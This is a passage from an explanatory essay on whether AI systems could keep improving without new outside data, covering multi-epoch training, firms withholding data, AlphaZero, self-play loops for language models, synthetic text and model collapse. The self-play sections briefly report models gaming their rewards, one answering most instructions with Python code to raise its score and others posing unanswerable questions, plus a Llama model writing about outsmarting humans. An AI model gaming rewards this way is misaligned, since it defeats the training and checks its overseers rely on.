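In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) went further with 100 million tokens. They saved many versions of a model during training, trained each new version partly on the predictions of the one before, and learned how much weight to give each version in the final average. After the equivalent of 960 passes through the text, their method did as well as a standard one would with about 12.9 times as much text. With 256 passes, the figure was already about 12 times.

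*A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (Yang, Miao and Bordelon, 2026) offers a partial explanation. Late in training, a model's predictions increasingly depend on random factors such as its starting parameters. Averaging the predictions of several models reduces this random variation, so the models can train for longer before the averaged predictions get worse.

A factor of 13 is impressive but small compared with a gap of 50,000 or more. Closing a 50,000-fold gap would take about four improvements of this size, multiplied together, and nobody knows whether that many exist. Mandal's 100 million tokens are about half of what Patel thinks a person hears and sees by adulthood, but the finished system answered only 49 per cent of a set of easy school science questions correctly. The experiments were also tiny by the standards of frontier training. Kim and colleagues tested up to 1.6 billion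 tokens, and their prediction that the gains will persist with more is an extrapolation.

The methods also use a lot of computing power, which is scarce in a software-only acceleration. The five models that Kim and colleagues trained together have 700 times as many parameters as the usual rule recommends for 200 million tokens, and each was trained on the text at least eight times. Training them therefore took more than 5,000 times the computing power of an ordinary single pass, a multiple that no laboratory could manage with 10 trillion tokens.

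But it could do something similar with a small, valuable dataset. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues further trained an existing language model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Eight models trained this way averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2 per cent for one model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. Part of the advantage came from better training settings that the larger run didn't use. Still, the experiment is closer to Davidson's third stage, in which a model that already knows a lot learns a new job from limited records.

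### Recording a thousand people in every job

Davidson's plan for the third stage is to record 1,000 people in each job for four months, with screen recordings and head-mounted cameras. That would give about 333 years of experience per job (1,000 × 4 ÷ 12), close to his figure of 300. If a new accountant takes three years to become good at her job, an AI system could learn about 100 times less efficiently than she did and still have enough data.

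Davidson's recordings probably wouldn't be enough with today's methods. Patel's lower estimate for self-driving cars is 1,000 times a teenager's 16 years of experience. That comes to 16,000 years, or about 50 times as much as the recordings. The plan therefore works only if the second stage has already produced a much better learning algorithm. Davidson expects such an algorithm to learn from messy recordings too, since people learn from messy experience.

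The cost needn't be an obstacle. Recording one job would take about 670,000 hours, assuming 2,000 working hours a year. Paying each person an extra $10 an hour to wear a camera would cost $6.7 million per job, or $6.7 billion for 1,000 jobs. Depue estimates that laboratories already spend about that much on outside data every year.

The recordings would still have gaps. Something that happens to each worker once in ten years would appear about 33 times, and a banking crisis that affects everyone at once might not appear at all. Some knowledge is also specific to one job, such as how a factory's oldest machine behaves in winter. Davidson says an AI system would have to learn this by following the one person who does the job, as an apprentice would, which would take longer.

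### Firms that refuse to share

Davidson is more worried that organisations won't hand over their data. Suppose an insurer has learned over 40 years which claims are likely to be fraudulent. If it lets a laboratory train a model on its files, the laboratory can sell the model to the insurer's competitors, and the insurer loses its advantage. Companies that sell AI to businesses now often promise never to train on their customers' data.

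A laboratory could offer an insurer more for its data than the insurer ever expected to earn, perhaps paying in the laboratory's own shares. It could do so because a model that helps the whole industry is worth more than one insurer's advantage. But the insurer might overestimate the value of its data, and its chief executive might prefer to keep running the company.

A company might also do better by waiting for the others to sell their data. Davidson illustrates this with three companies that supply bread, butter and cheese for sandwiches, each making $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry's profits rise from $3 to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the third company has the only missing ingredient and can demand $4 of those profits. That leaves the two sellers with $1 between them, down from $2. Even if all three planned to sell, at least one would get $3 or less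 and could hope for $4 by pulling out. All three could gain from an equal split, but they might never agree on one. Davidson isn't sure how realistic this is.

Davidson is more hopeful about exclusive deals, in which the laboratory would train a model on the insurer's files and let only that insurer use it. The insurer would keep its advantage, although the model would learn more slowly than one trained on every insurer's files. Such deals could still fail if companies didn't trust the laboratory, employees resisted training their own replacements, or privacy law blocked them. Davidson thinks competition would usually overcome these obstacles, because an insurer that refused to use AI would lose customers to one that used it. He guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most of the work within a year of the explosion.

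That guess is very uncertain because it depends on an algorithm nobody has invented and on how thousands of companies would behave. It also doesn't cover organisations with little competition, such as courts and many public hospitals, which could refuse for much longer.

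## Chess and geography: where a model can produce its own data

The rules of chess fit on a few pages and determine the result of every possible game, so a laboratory with enough computing power can produce as many correct examples as it wants. Nobody can withhold this data from a laboratory the way an insurer can withhold its records of which claims were fraudulent. Geography is nearly the opposite, because no rule determines where the towns in a region are, and somebody has to survey the region to find out.

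Most work falls between chess and geography. The amount of data AI systems could produce for themselves therefore depends on how many kinds of work are like chess, and especially on whether AI research is.

### How AlphaZero learned chess

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo initially learned from databases of games, while its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing against itself (textbook *Learning to Play*, 2026). Silver, Hubert and colleagues then applied a more general version, AlphaZero, to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). They gave it the rules and random starting parameters, so at first it played more or less at random.

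AlphaZero uses a neural network that takes a chess position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Training repeats four steps:

1. Play. The program plays both sides. Before each move it runs 800 simulations, which follow possible lines of play from the current position. They favour moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, and that few simulations have tried. The program then picks a move with a probability proportional to the number of simulations that tried it.
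2. Score. When the game ends, the rules give the result *z*, which is +1, 0 or −1.
3. Update. For positions from these games, training adjusts the network to reduce

   (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p*,

   where *v* is the network's estimate of the result, *p* is its probability for a move, *π* is the share of simulations that tried that move, and the sum runs over all the moves. (The full formula also has a term that keeps the parameters small.)
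4. Repeat. The updated network plays the next games.

Suppose the network gives a queen sacrifice a probability of 2 per cent, but simulated play shows that it forces checkmate, so 70 per cent of the simulations end up trying it. Training then pushes the network's probability towards 70 per cent. The simulations can improve on the network's first estimate because the program can compute exactly which position follows each move. The next search starts from a better estimate, so it can find moves that the last one missed. AlphaZero's training data therefore remained better than the network's play without search, even though there was no stronger player to copy.

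AlphaZero trained on chess for nine hours, playing 44 million games against itself. After four hours, it overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program. In a 100-game match against Stockfish at the end of training, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. During training, it also discovered each of the 12 openings that people play most often, although self-play couldn't have taught it their names.

The nine hours are a little misleading, because Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to play the games and 64 newer ones to train the network. DeepMind didn't need to pay chess players for the data, but producing it took 45,000 chip-hours, compared with fewer than 600 for learning from it.

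### Ten thousand towns

A hypothetical example shows why geography is different from chess. A region measuring 1,000 by 1,000 kilometres has 10,000 named towns, and a laboratory wants its model to know each town's position to the nearest kilometre.

The region has a million one-kilometre squares. If the model has no idea where a town is, it needs

log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 20 bits

of information to place it. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the possibilities, such as whether the town is in the western half of the region. Twenty such answers are enough to find the right square. All the towns together need about 200,000 bits, or 25 kilobytes, which is less than a small photograph. But the model can't calculate any of it. The information has to come from observation, by a surveyor or a satellite, for example.

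General knowledge can reduce the amount of information that has to come from observation. Suppose the model has learned that towns are always near rivers and has a map on which only a tenth of the squares are near a river. Locating each town then takes about 3.3 fewer bits, but the other 16.6 still have to come from observation.

Once the model has the coordinates, it can work out a great deal. If one town is 300 kilometres east and 400 kilometres north of another, the distance between them is √(300² + 400²) = 500 kilometres. The region has

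10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000

pairs of towns, so the model can calculate almost 50 million distances. If it writes each one as a sentence of 20 tokens, it produces about a billion tokens of training data from 25 kilobytes of facts.

Practice on this data might help a model answer questions about distances without a calculation, or plan delivery routes better. But none of the sentences contains a new fact about the region. If the surveyor missed a town, it won't appear in any of them. If she put a town in the wrong place, 9,999 distances depend on the mistake, and the model can't find it by comparing them, because they are all consistent.

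### What processing can't add

Information theory has a general version of this point, called the data-processing inequality. Let *X* be the true positions of the towns, *Y* everything the model has learned from, and *Z* anything it writes using only *Y* and random choices. Let *I*(*X*; *Y*) be the mutual information between *X* and *Y*, which is the number of bits by which knowing *Y* reduces uncertainty about *X*. Then

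*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*).

In words, processing data can't increase the information it contains about the world. If the survey covers 6,000 of the towns, *Y* contains about 120,000 bits about their positions. If the model has no other information about the region, its output can't contain more than that, however much it writes and however capable it is.

A model can still learn from its own output. In chess, the rules determine the best moves in every position. Someone with unlimited computing power could work them all out, so in the theorem's sense there is nothing left to find out. Real computers are limited, so it is very useful to work out some of the consequences in advance and store them. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) points out that the program that generates AlphaZero's games is short, while the trained network is vastly larger because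 it stores what the program learned.

The inequality also doesn't apply when the model gets new observations. If the model guesses where a town is and a surveyor checks, her answer is new information. How much information it provides depends on the question. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can locate a town on a grid of a million squares, but guessing one square at a time would take about 500,000 guesses on average.

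The same is true of tests that only report whether a model passed. Each result provides one bit of information if the model passes half the time, but only 0.14 bits on average if it passes 2 per cent of the time. A verifier can therefore add information the model didn't have, but very slowly if the model nearly always fails.

A laboratory may also need much less data than it seems, if the facts follow a simple pattern. If the towns stood on a perfectly regular grid, the positions of three neighbours would be enough to calculate the rest. The economist Tom Cunningham (2026), in *Knowledge-Creating LLMs*, argues that thinking harder can reduce the need for new experiments if a subject has a simple underlying pattern, but that nothing can replace data if it has a very large number of independent parts. He adds that many subjects have turned out to be simpler than they looked. Astronomers, for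 example, can calculate the positions of the planets from a few measurements and the law of gravity.

So it is hard to know in advance how much of a subject AI systems could work out for themselves. But Cunningham thinks that on plain factual questions, a model stops improving once it has collected the documented facts, and only new facts can improve it further.

### Patterns without facts

In the conference talk *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Anna Rogers (2026) argues that language is more like geography than chess. The "bitter lesson" is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that general methods using a lot of computing power have beaten methods built on human knowledge. Chess and Go are two of the standard examples. Rogers replies that a model can generate the information it needs in games but not in language. A model can write more summaries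 to teach another model what a summary looks like, but it can't generate true facts to put in them.

The objection is convincing for facts. But text also teaches models patterns that have little to do with any particular fact, and Cowsik and colleagues tested whether a model could learn some of those from computation alone. They initialised two small networks, a generator and a learner, with random parameters. The generator writes short programs in a very simple programming language, a computer runs them, and the learner is trained to predict their output. Neither network trains on any text, images or sound from the real world.

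The difficult part was deciding which programs to reward. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding output that the learner found hard to predict, but a program can do that by printing random numbers, which teach the learner nothing. They instead rewarded a program if training on its output would change the learner's parameters in a similar direction to the learner's recent progress. The generator then produced programs that print recognisable sequences, such as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. That sequence appeared within 512 rounds of training, while none of 164 million randomly written programs printed it.

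As Cowsik and colleagues spent more computing power on this process, the learner steadily got better at predicting English text, images, music and speech. After seeing enough examples, it could also reverse a string of characters with almost 100 per cent accuracy. They explain this by dividing the data term in the formula for a model's prediction penalty into two:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*c^*β* + *C*/*D*u^*γ*.

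*N* is the number of parameters, as before. *D*c is the amount of "contingent" information, or facts about a particular world, and *D*u is the amount of data on patterns that many subjects share, such as copying and repetition. Self-play shrinks the last term by increasing *D*u, but it doesn't change *D*c, so the penalty levels off at a higher value than it would with real data. Cowsik and colleagues conclude that facts about a world have to come from interaction with that world.

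The formula is the researchers' interpretation of their results, and they didn't measure the two kinds of data separately. Their models had fewer than 25 million parameters, less than a thousandth the size of the larger Olmo 3 model. Still, the experiment suggests that a laboratory could generate part of what pre-training provides but would have to get the rest from outside.

### Where other kinds of work fall

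Three tests help place other fields between chess and geography: whether people know the rules, whether answers are easy to check, and whether the experiments can run on a computer.

| Field | Known rules? | Cheap verifier? | Experiments on a computer? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mathematics | Yes | Yes, for formal proofs | Yes |
| Programming | Yes | Partly | Mostly |
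| AI research | No | For small experiments | Yes |
| Law | Partly | For a few tasks | No |
| Factory work | Partly | Often | Only in simulation |
| Medicine | Partly | Rarely | Rarely |
| Geography | No | No | No |

In mathematics, a proof checker can confirm that each step of a formal proof follows from the steps before it. A model could therefore set itself problems, attempt them and learn from the proofs that pass. But the checker doesn't test whether a theorem is worth proving. A model could produce an endless list of true statements such as 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 1 = 3 without learning anything useful, so something else has to guide its choice of problems.

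Programming is similar, since a computer can run a program and compare its output with the expected result, but it can be hard to know what result to expect. Suppose a shop wants a program that gives regular customers a 10 per cent discount. A test can check the arithmetic, but only the shop's owner can say whether someone who bought two things last year is a regular customer. Models can practise the technical part of programming by themselves much more easily than they can practise finding out what people want.

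Some legal work is similar to chess because written rules determine the answer. In the tax case that Surge AI created, the date when Anna stops qualifying follows from such a rule, so a program could produce thousands of versions with different dates and correct answers. But if a landlord and a tenant disagree about whether a carpet stain is normal wear, the answer may depend on the judge, and the lawyers might wait months to hear it. Courts and parliaments also keep making new law, which a model can't derive from the old law.

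In factory work, a worker can often check a finished part in seconds by measuring it, but a machine has to make the part first. If that takes three minutes, one machine would need about 250 years to make 44 million parts, the number of games AlphaZero played in nine hours. A simulation would be much faster, but it would include only what engineers already know about the machine.

Medicine is harder still. A model can practise calculating doses from a patient's weight, but nobody can work out from known rules whether a new drug helps people. Doctors have to give it to patients and wait, and verifying its effect on five-year survival takes five years. Cunningham notes the common claim that an automated biologist would still need a laboratory, and that an automated AI researcher would need a lot of chips.

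### AI research

Unlike chess, AI research has no rules for predicting whether a new training method will work in a large model, so researchers have to try it. The experiment takes place inside the data centre and its result is a new observation, so the data-processing inequality doesn't prevent AI systems from learning more about AI than people have ever written down. They can't produce facts about towns this way.

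Something like this already happens on well-defined problems. In AlphaEvolve, a Google system, language models suggest changes to a program and a computer measures the results. According to a report that Cunningham quotes, AlphaEvolve found a more efficient way to schedule work in data centres and sped up the training of the language model it uses. He also cites Anthropic's result on a task to make code run faster, in which Claude Opus 4.6's best solution, with an experimental setup, ran 427 times as fast as the starting version. These tasks suit self-improvement because the goal is a number and a computer can check each attempt quickly.

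Much AI research takes far longer to check. AlphaZero produced about 1,000 games for every chip-hour spent on playing, while even a small training experiment might take 100 chip-hours. Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 chips, which gives it 2.4 million chip-hours a day. If it used all of them for experiments, it could run:

| Chip-hours per experiment | Experiments per day |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 24,000 |
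| 10,000 | 240 |
| 1.4 million, about as many as the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model took | fewer than 2 |

These figures are generous, because a real laboratory also needs chips to run the AI researchers and serve customers. Large experiments can also take weeks, and adding chips shortens them only up to a point.

The laboratory could do most of its research with small experiments, as human researchers do now. Its 24,000 results a day would be a lot of data for learning which ideas tend to work. But a method that helps a small model may not help a large one, so the laboratory would still need some expensive runs to find out when small experiments mislead. AI systems would have much less practice at the decisions that matter most, such as which method to use in the next big model.

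Lambert points out that a better score in the laboratory also doesn't guarantee a more useful model. AI systems could probably become very good at AI research without outside data before they became good at medicine or factory work, but they would learn more slowly than chess suggests.

### Language models that set their own tasks

Several research groups have tried to build an AlphaZero-like loop for language models. The clearest early success was *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), in which one model both invents programming tasks and solves them, and a computer checks the answers by running Python code.

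Each task has a program, an input and an output. For example, a program might remove repeated numbers from a list and add up the rest. If the input is 2, 2 and 5, the output is 7. The model can practise in three ways:

- It sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
- It sees the program and the output, and finds an input that would produce it. Any correct input counts, such as 3 and 4.
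- It sees several inputs and outputs with a short description, and writes the program.

The computer first runs each proposed program to get the correct output. It rejects programs that crash, use risky functions or give different results when run twice. The model then attempts the task several times. If it always succeeds or always fails, it gets no reward for inventing the task. Otherwise, its reward is 1 minus its success rate. The reward is 0.875 for a task it solves once in eight attempts and 0.125 for one it solves seven times, which favors tasks it can only just solve.

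Zhao and colleagues started from existing models that had already learned from human text, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. They gave the loop one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and no other tasks. They then tested the models on standard programming and mathematics problems:

| Starting model | Average score before | Average score after | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
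| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |

The 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on problems people collected. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, even though this training used only code. This is good evidence that a model can improve without new tasks from people if a computer can check its answers, and that some of the improvement carries over to related work.

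These results are weaker evidence that such a loop could keep going for long. Larger Qwen models gained more, which is encouraging, and the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models were still improving on tasks like those they practised when the smallest had levelled off. But the Llama model gained much less, and ordinary training on collected problems helped it more. The loop may have partly taught the models to make better use of what they had already learned from human text. When Zhao and colleagues trained the model only to solve tasks, and not to invent better ones, it gained 5.6 points, compared with 7 for the full method. So learning to set better tasks, the part that would have to keep working in an acceleration, contributed only a small share of the gain.

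The Llama model also wrote some worrying text, including a statement that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues say systems that train themselves will still need people to oversee them.

### When no program can check the answer

Most self-play research on language models deals with code and mathematics because automatic verifiers exist there, as *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) explains. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried self-play without such a verifier, using a 3-billion-parameter model from Meta's Llama family. The model tries to write instructions that lead to low-scoring answers, then switches roles and tries to get high scores for following them. A separate reward model scores the answers.

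GPT-4o compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. A model no better than the original would win about a third of the comparisons, lose a third and tie the rest. The self-play model won 40.6 per cent. Ordinary reinforcement learning on an existing set of instructions gave almost the same result, 40.9 per cent, and adding self-play afterwards raised it to 43.1 per cent. The extra training helped most with open-ended conversation, but made the model worse on one set of questions like those that chatbot users ask.

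Some of the runs went wrong. With one reward model, the language model learned to answer most instructions with Python code, whether or not they asked for it, because this raised its score. Kuba and colleagues found that having the original model rate the quality of each exchange prevented the decline and allowed training to continue more or less indefinitely. But continued training won't necessarily keep improving the model. They expect the reward model's judgement and human knowledge of the physical world to limit what this method can achieve.

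One of their examples shows how this could happen. After 1,000 rounds, the model generated a request for instructions for building a submarine that could dive to 100 metres. Its answer put the pressure at that depth at about 1,000 times that at sea level, when the correct figure is about 11 times. A better model would probably have learned this from its training data, but the loop had no way to measure water pressure, so it couldn't correct the error if the reward model hadn't learned the right figure either.

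Another approach is to treat the model's most common answer as the correct one. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) describes R-Zero, a system from 2025, as working this way. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question nine times. If each answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right 73 per cent of the time, so training on it helps. If each answer has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority is right 27 per cent of the time, and training makes the model more confident in its mistake. Voting can make a model more reliable on questions it mostly gets right, but it can't supply missing facts, such as where a town is.

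*SPADE* (2026) reports that R-Zero stopped improving after a few rounds. Part of the reason may be that models learn to exploit the reward for setting tasks. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) discusses research that blames this for the plateau in long runs. For example, if a model earns more for questions on which its answers disagree, it could ask how long "the bridge" is without naming a bridge. The answers would vary, but nobody could learn anything from them. Another problem, identified in *R-Diverse* (2026), is that new questions can look different but test the same skill. A model could ask about trains, boats and cyclists in questions that all need the same equation.

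*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes a study that found self-play normally collapses unless the system both controls what enters the training set and ties its rewards to reality. This fits the difference between Absolute Zero, which runs every program, and systems that rely on a model's judgment. But nearly all the published experiments used small models for short periods, and a frontier laboratory could have solved some of these problems without announcing it.

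Researchers are also looking for better substitutes for a verifier. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge along with the model that sets the tasks and the model that solves them. The judge learns from pairs of answers ranked by how the models produced them. For instance, it learns to prefer an answer the solver built by splitting a task into parts and combining the results over one it wrote in a single attempt. Chu and colleagues found that updating the judge was the main reason their system kept improving. The method should work where taking more care usually gives a better answer. It wouldn't help with the towns, because a model with no information about their positions would still be guessing after splitting the question into parts.

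Other systems bring in facts from documents. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes SPICE, which generates both its questions and its reference answers from existing texts. *SPADE* describes a system that uses a knowledge base in a similar way and kept improving past the point where R-Zero stopped. Documents let a model practise on facts it didn't know at the start, but somebody outside the loop had to discover those facts and write them down.

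## What model-written text adds

Self-play between language models is still mostly experimental, but laboratories already train on large amounts of model-written text. According to The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data …*, Microsoft used roughly 400 billion synthetic tokens for its 2024 model Phi-4, and Nvidia has published about 10 trillion tokens of model-written pre-training text for its Nemotron family. Nvidia's total is two thirds of the number of tokens Meta used to train Llama 3. *It's All Training* (2026), by researchers at the AI company Pleias and several European universities, lists MiniMax, Nvidia and the makers of Kimi among the developers that reword existing text for their main models. It also notes that frontier laboratories keep their synthetic datasets private.

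How much a new model can learn from this text depends on where the information in it came from. Take the gardener who wrote on a forum that her tomatoes failed on a north-facing balcony. A laboratory could use a model to write about tomatoes in four ways:

| Method | What the model writes | Where the information comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewording | The gardener's post as a question and answer | The gardener |
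| Expansion | Many short texts on how the balcony, the light and the plants are connected | The gardener, plus what the writing model already knew |
| Distillation | A stronger model's answer to a question about balcony tomatoes | The stronger model's training |
| Free generation | An article about tomatoes, with no source to work from | The writing model's own training |

Model-written text can make existing information much easier to learn, but because of the data-processing inequality, it can't add a fact that was missing from both the source text and the model.

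### Rewording and expansion

Laboratories can train a model on a good page several times, but the benefit falls off after about four passes. According to *It's All Training*, Pratyush Maini and colleagues found in 2024 that rewording a page helped a model remember the contents better than repeating the page word for word. A later project, BeyondWeb, found little further benefit from using rewriting models with more than about 3 billion parameters, so a laboratory doesn't need its best model to reword pages.

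Rewording also has diminishing returns. In the Stanford thesis *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), Zitong Yang tested this on 265 articles and short books totalling 1.3 million tokens. Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, had to answer 4,609 multiple-choice questions about them from memory. It got 39.5 per cent right before any extra training, and slightly fewer after training on the original texts. Training on repeated rewordings, up to 38 million tokens of them, raised the score much more slowly than Yang's own method, EntiGraph, did.

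EntiGraph expands the articles in two steps. A model first lists the people, places and ideas in an article. It then writes about how each pair or group of three is related in that article. A list of 30 entries gives the model 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three to write about. Yang used GPT-4 to turn the 1.3 million tokens into 455 million, 350 times as many. After training on the new text, Llama 3 answered 56.2 per cent of the questions correctly.

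Most of this improvement doesn't seem to have come from GPT-4's own knowledge. GPT-4 scored only 51.3 per cent when it had to answer from memory. Yang repeated the experiment with a writing model about the same size as the model he was training. The scores were lower, but they rose at the same rate as the amount of text grew and still passed GPT-4's.

According to Yang, expansion helps by writing out connections that the source only implies. Suppose one page of a story says that Ilsa owns the mill, and another says that the mill burned down. A model trained on both pages may still fail to answer a question about what happened to Ilsa's property, but an expanded text can state that Ilsa's mill burned down. Yang's mathematical model of this process predicts that accuracy levels off once the text covers all the implied connections.

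For comparison, Yang let the original Llama 3 search the articles while it answered, which raised its score to 60.4 per cent. Expansion therefore gave about 80 per cent of the improvement that search did. The model-written text was fairly accurate. In a sample of 150 sentences, about half were matters of opinion, and the articles supported 94 per cent of the rest. Yang expects more errors with harder material, such as research papers.

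Model-written text could reduce the paradigm tax, the skill that AI systems would lose if they invented a method that nobody had written tutorials about, because they could expand their own technical report into the missing tutorials. The closest test so far used transcripts of 15 lectures from technical courses, including machine learning. Expanding the transcripts from 124,000 tokens to 32 million raised Llama 3's exam score from 48.3 to 53.9 per cent. The gain was modest, and the subject wasn't new to the model.

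Pleias used expansion for all of a model's training. Its dataset, SYNTH, starts from 58,698 Wikipedia articles and a few thousand other pages. Models turn these into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers, along with exercises such as arithmetic and editing. In about a fifth of the main question set, the right response is to refuse, correct the question or express doubt, so that the trained model doesn't learn to answer everything confidently.

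The researchers then trained three identical 600-million-parameter models, one each on SYNTH, English Wikipedia, and a collection of educational PDF documents. They gave the two models trained on human text extra training in answering questions, because otherwise those models couldn't produce valid multiple-choice answers. The SYNTH model still scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points higher on open-ended ones.

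This is a well-controlled comparison of what a small model learns from each dataset, but it doesn't show that 58,698 articles are enough to produce a capable model. Existing models trained on far more text generated SYNTH's questions and answers, and a frontier model supplied the examples of good reasoning. The SYNTH models also did much worse than an ordinary model of similar size on tests where broad knowledge of the web helps, which the researchers attribute to the limited set of sources.

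### Copying a stronger model

SYNTH relies partly on distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers. Distillation can work with very little training. In another experiment in the thesis, Yang and his co-authors collected 1,000 difficult questions and had Google's Gemini write out its reasoning for each. Training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the results took 26 minutes on 16 chips, and the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 26.7 to 50 per cent.

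About half of the answers in the training set were wrong, so the Qwen model can't have improved mainly by learning correct mathematics from Gemini. Yang concludes that the model already had most of the ability from pre-training and that the examples taught it to reason at length. Training on more examples can bring out more of that ability. A similar model trained on 800,000 of DeepSeek R1's answers scored 72.6 per cent, still below R1's 79.8.

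Companies also copy their competitors this way. Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Epoch AI). Distillation between companies helps those that are behind catch up, but it can't explain how the leading company gets further ahead.

A leading laboratory can still distil its own models. According to *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, some laboratories train large models that they never release, because running them for customers would cost too much, and use them to write training data for smaller ones. In a software-only acceleration, a laboratory that copied its best AI researcher into a model a tenth of the size, without losing much ability, could run about ten times as many copies on the same chips. The smaller model would know nothing that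 the larger one didn't, but the laboratory would have much more research labour. The large model would still need its own source of improvement, such as Davidson's method of training each model on the best results of its predecessor's long thinking.

### When models learn from their own output

With no source to work from, models tend to write the same few things. In a quick test mentioned in the *Jagged* essay, Claude wrote several short stories about historic events, and three out of four were about the Lighthouse of Alexandria. Microsoft had a related problem with Phi-1.5, a small 2023 model trained mostly on synthetic textbooks. It matched much larger models on tests, but text written to a single template lacks variety, and Microsoft put selected web pages back into the training data for later Phi models.

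The problem can get worse if each model learns from the last one's output. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) found that models trained this way deteriorate, an effect researchers now call model collapse. They first reported it in 2023, in experiments with simple statistical models, image generators and language models. In each round, a new model learned from a fixed number of samples generated by the previous one.

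Rare things disappear first. Suppose a word appears once in a corpus of a million words, and a model that has learned the word frequencies perfectly writes another million. The chance that the word never appears is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 37 per cent.

If each model trains only on text written by the previous one, a word missing from that text is lost to all later models. A word that appears ten times is very unlikely to vanish in one round, but its count drifts up and down and may eventually reach zero. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves that the number of rounds before a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it appeared in the original text. A fact about one village that only two people had recorded would be among the first to disappear.

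Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that these experiments throw away the original data, which no laboratory has to do. They trained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories with 470 million tokens. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size, and the next model learned either from the new stories alone or from all the stories so far, including the originals. The table gives the average next-token penalty on held-out stories for the smallest model, which has 9 million parameters; lower is better.

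| Training data in each round | Round 1 | Round 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the latest model's stories | 1.82 | 2.39 |
| Only the latest model's stories, but more of them each round | 1.82 | 2.18 |
| The original stories and all the later ones | 1.82 | 1.74 |

By round 10, the model that learned only from the latest stories had a penalty of 2.91, meaning it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 5 per cent, down from 16 per cent in round 1. When the models chose likely words more often, the penalty reached 9.85. The larger models, with up to 126 million parameters, showed the same pattern over four rounds.

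So keeping the original data prevented collapse. (The original data was also model-written, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories.) It is less clear whether the models learned anything from the added stories, because the full collection was four times as large by round 4, so the model also trained for four times as long. In a further test with only a fifth of the stories, adding three rounds of model-written stories reduced the penalty from 2.56 to 2.28, but training on the original stories three times reduced it to 1.99.

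Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a result for a much simpler kind of model, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If the first model's error is *E*₁, the error in round *n* is

*E*ₙ = *n* × *E*₁

when new data replace the old, and

*E*ₙ = (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²) × *E*₁

when data accumulate. The second sum never exceeds 1.65, because each new batch makes up a smaller share of the total. After ten rounds, the error is ten times the original in the first case and 1.55 times in the second. However, it never falls below *E*₁. In this model, keeping the old data limits the damage from synthetic data, but the synthetic data never helps.

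Later work adds two qualifications. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports that adding too much synthetic text can leave a model worse than one trained on the real data alone. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) lists two main ways to avoid collapse: keep all the old data, or add new real data in every round. A laboratory cut off from the outside world could keep its old data on any subject, but it could add new real data only on subjects it can observe inside the data centre.

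Model collapse is a weak argument against a software-only acceleration, because a lab can keep its copy of the web and filter what its models write. But an acceleration also needs each round to produce a better model, and avoiding collapse doesn't ensure that.

### Improving without a teacher

Yang tested whether a model could improve its own pre-training data with no stronger model to copy. The method has three steps:

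1. Search the training data for pairs of related documents, such as a paper about the Transformer and a program that implements it.
2. Train the model further, so that it writes the second document when given the first.
3. Give it documents from the training data and have it write new, related ones.

A new model then trains on both the original and the synthetic documents. Yang compared it with two others that trained on the same total number of tokens. One trained on the original documents 20 times over, and the other had 10 to 20 times as much human text. The table shows their average scores, in per cent, on six question-answering tests.

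| Model size and total training tokens | Original text, repeated | Original plus synthetic text | Much more human text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | 47.7 | 50.0 | 53.2 |
| 3 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 55.4 | 56.2 | 57.1 |
| 6 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 58.3 | 59.6 | 60.6 |

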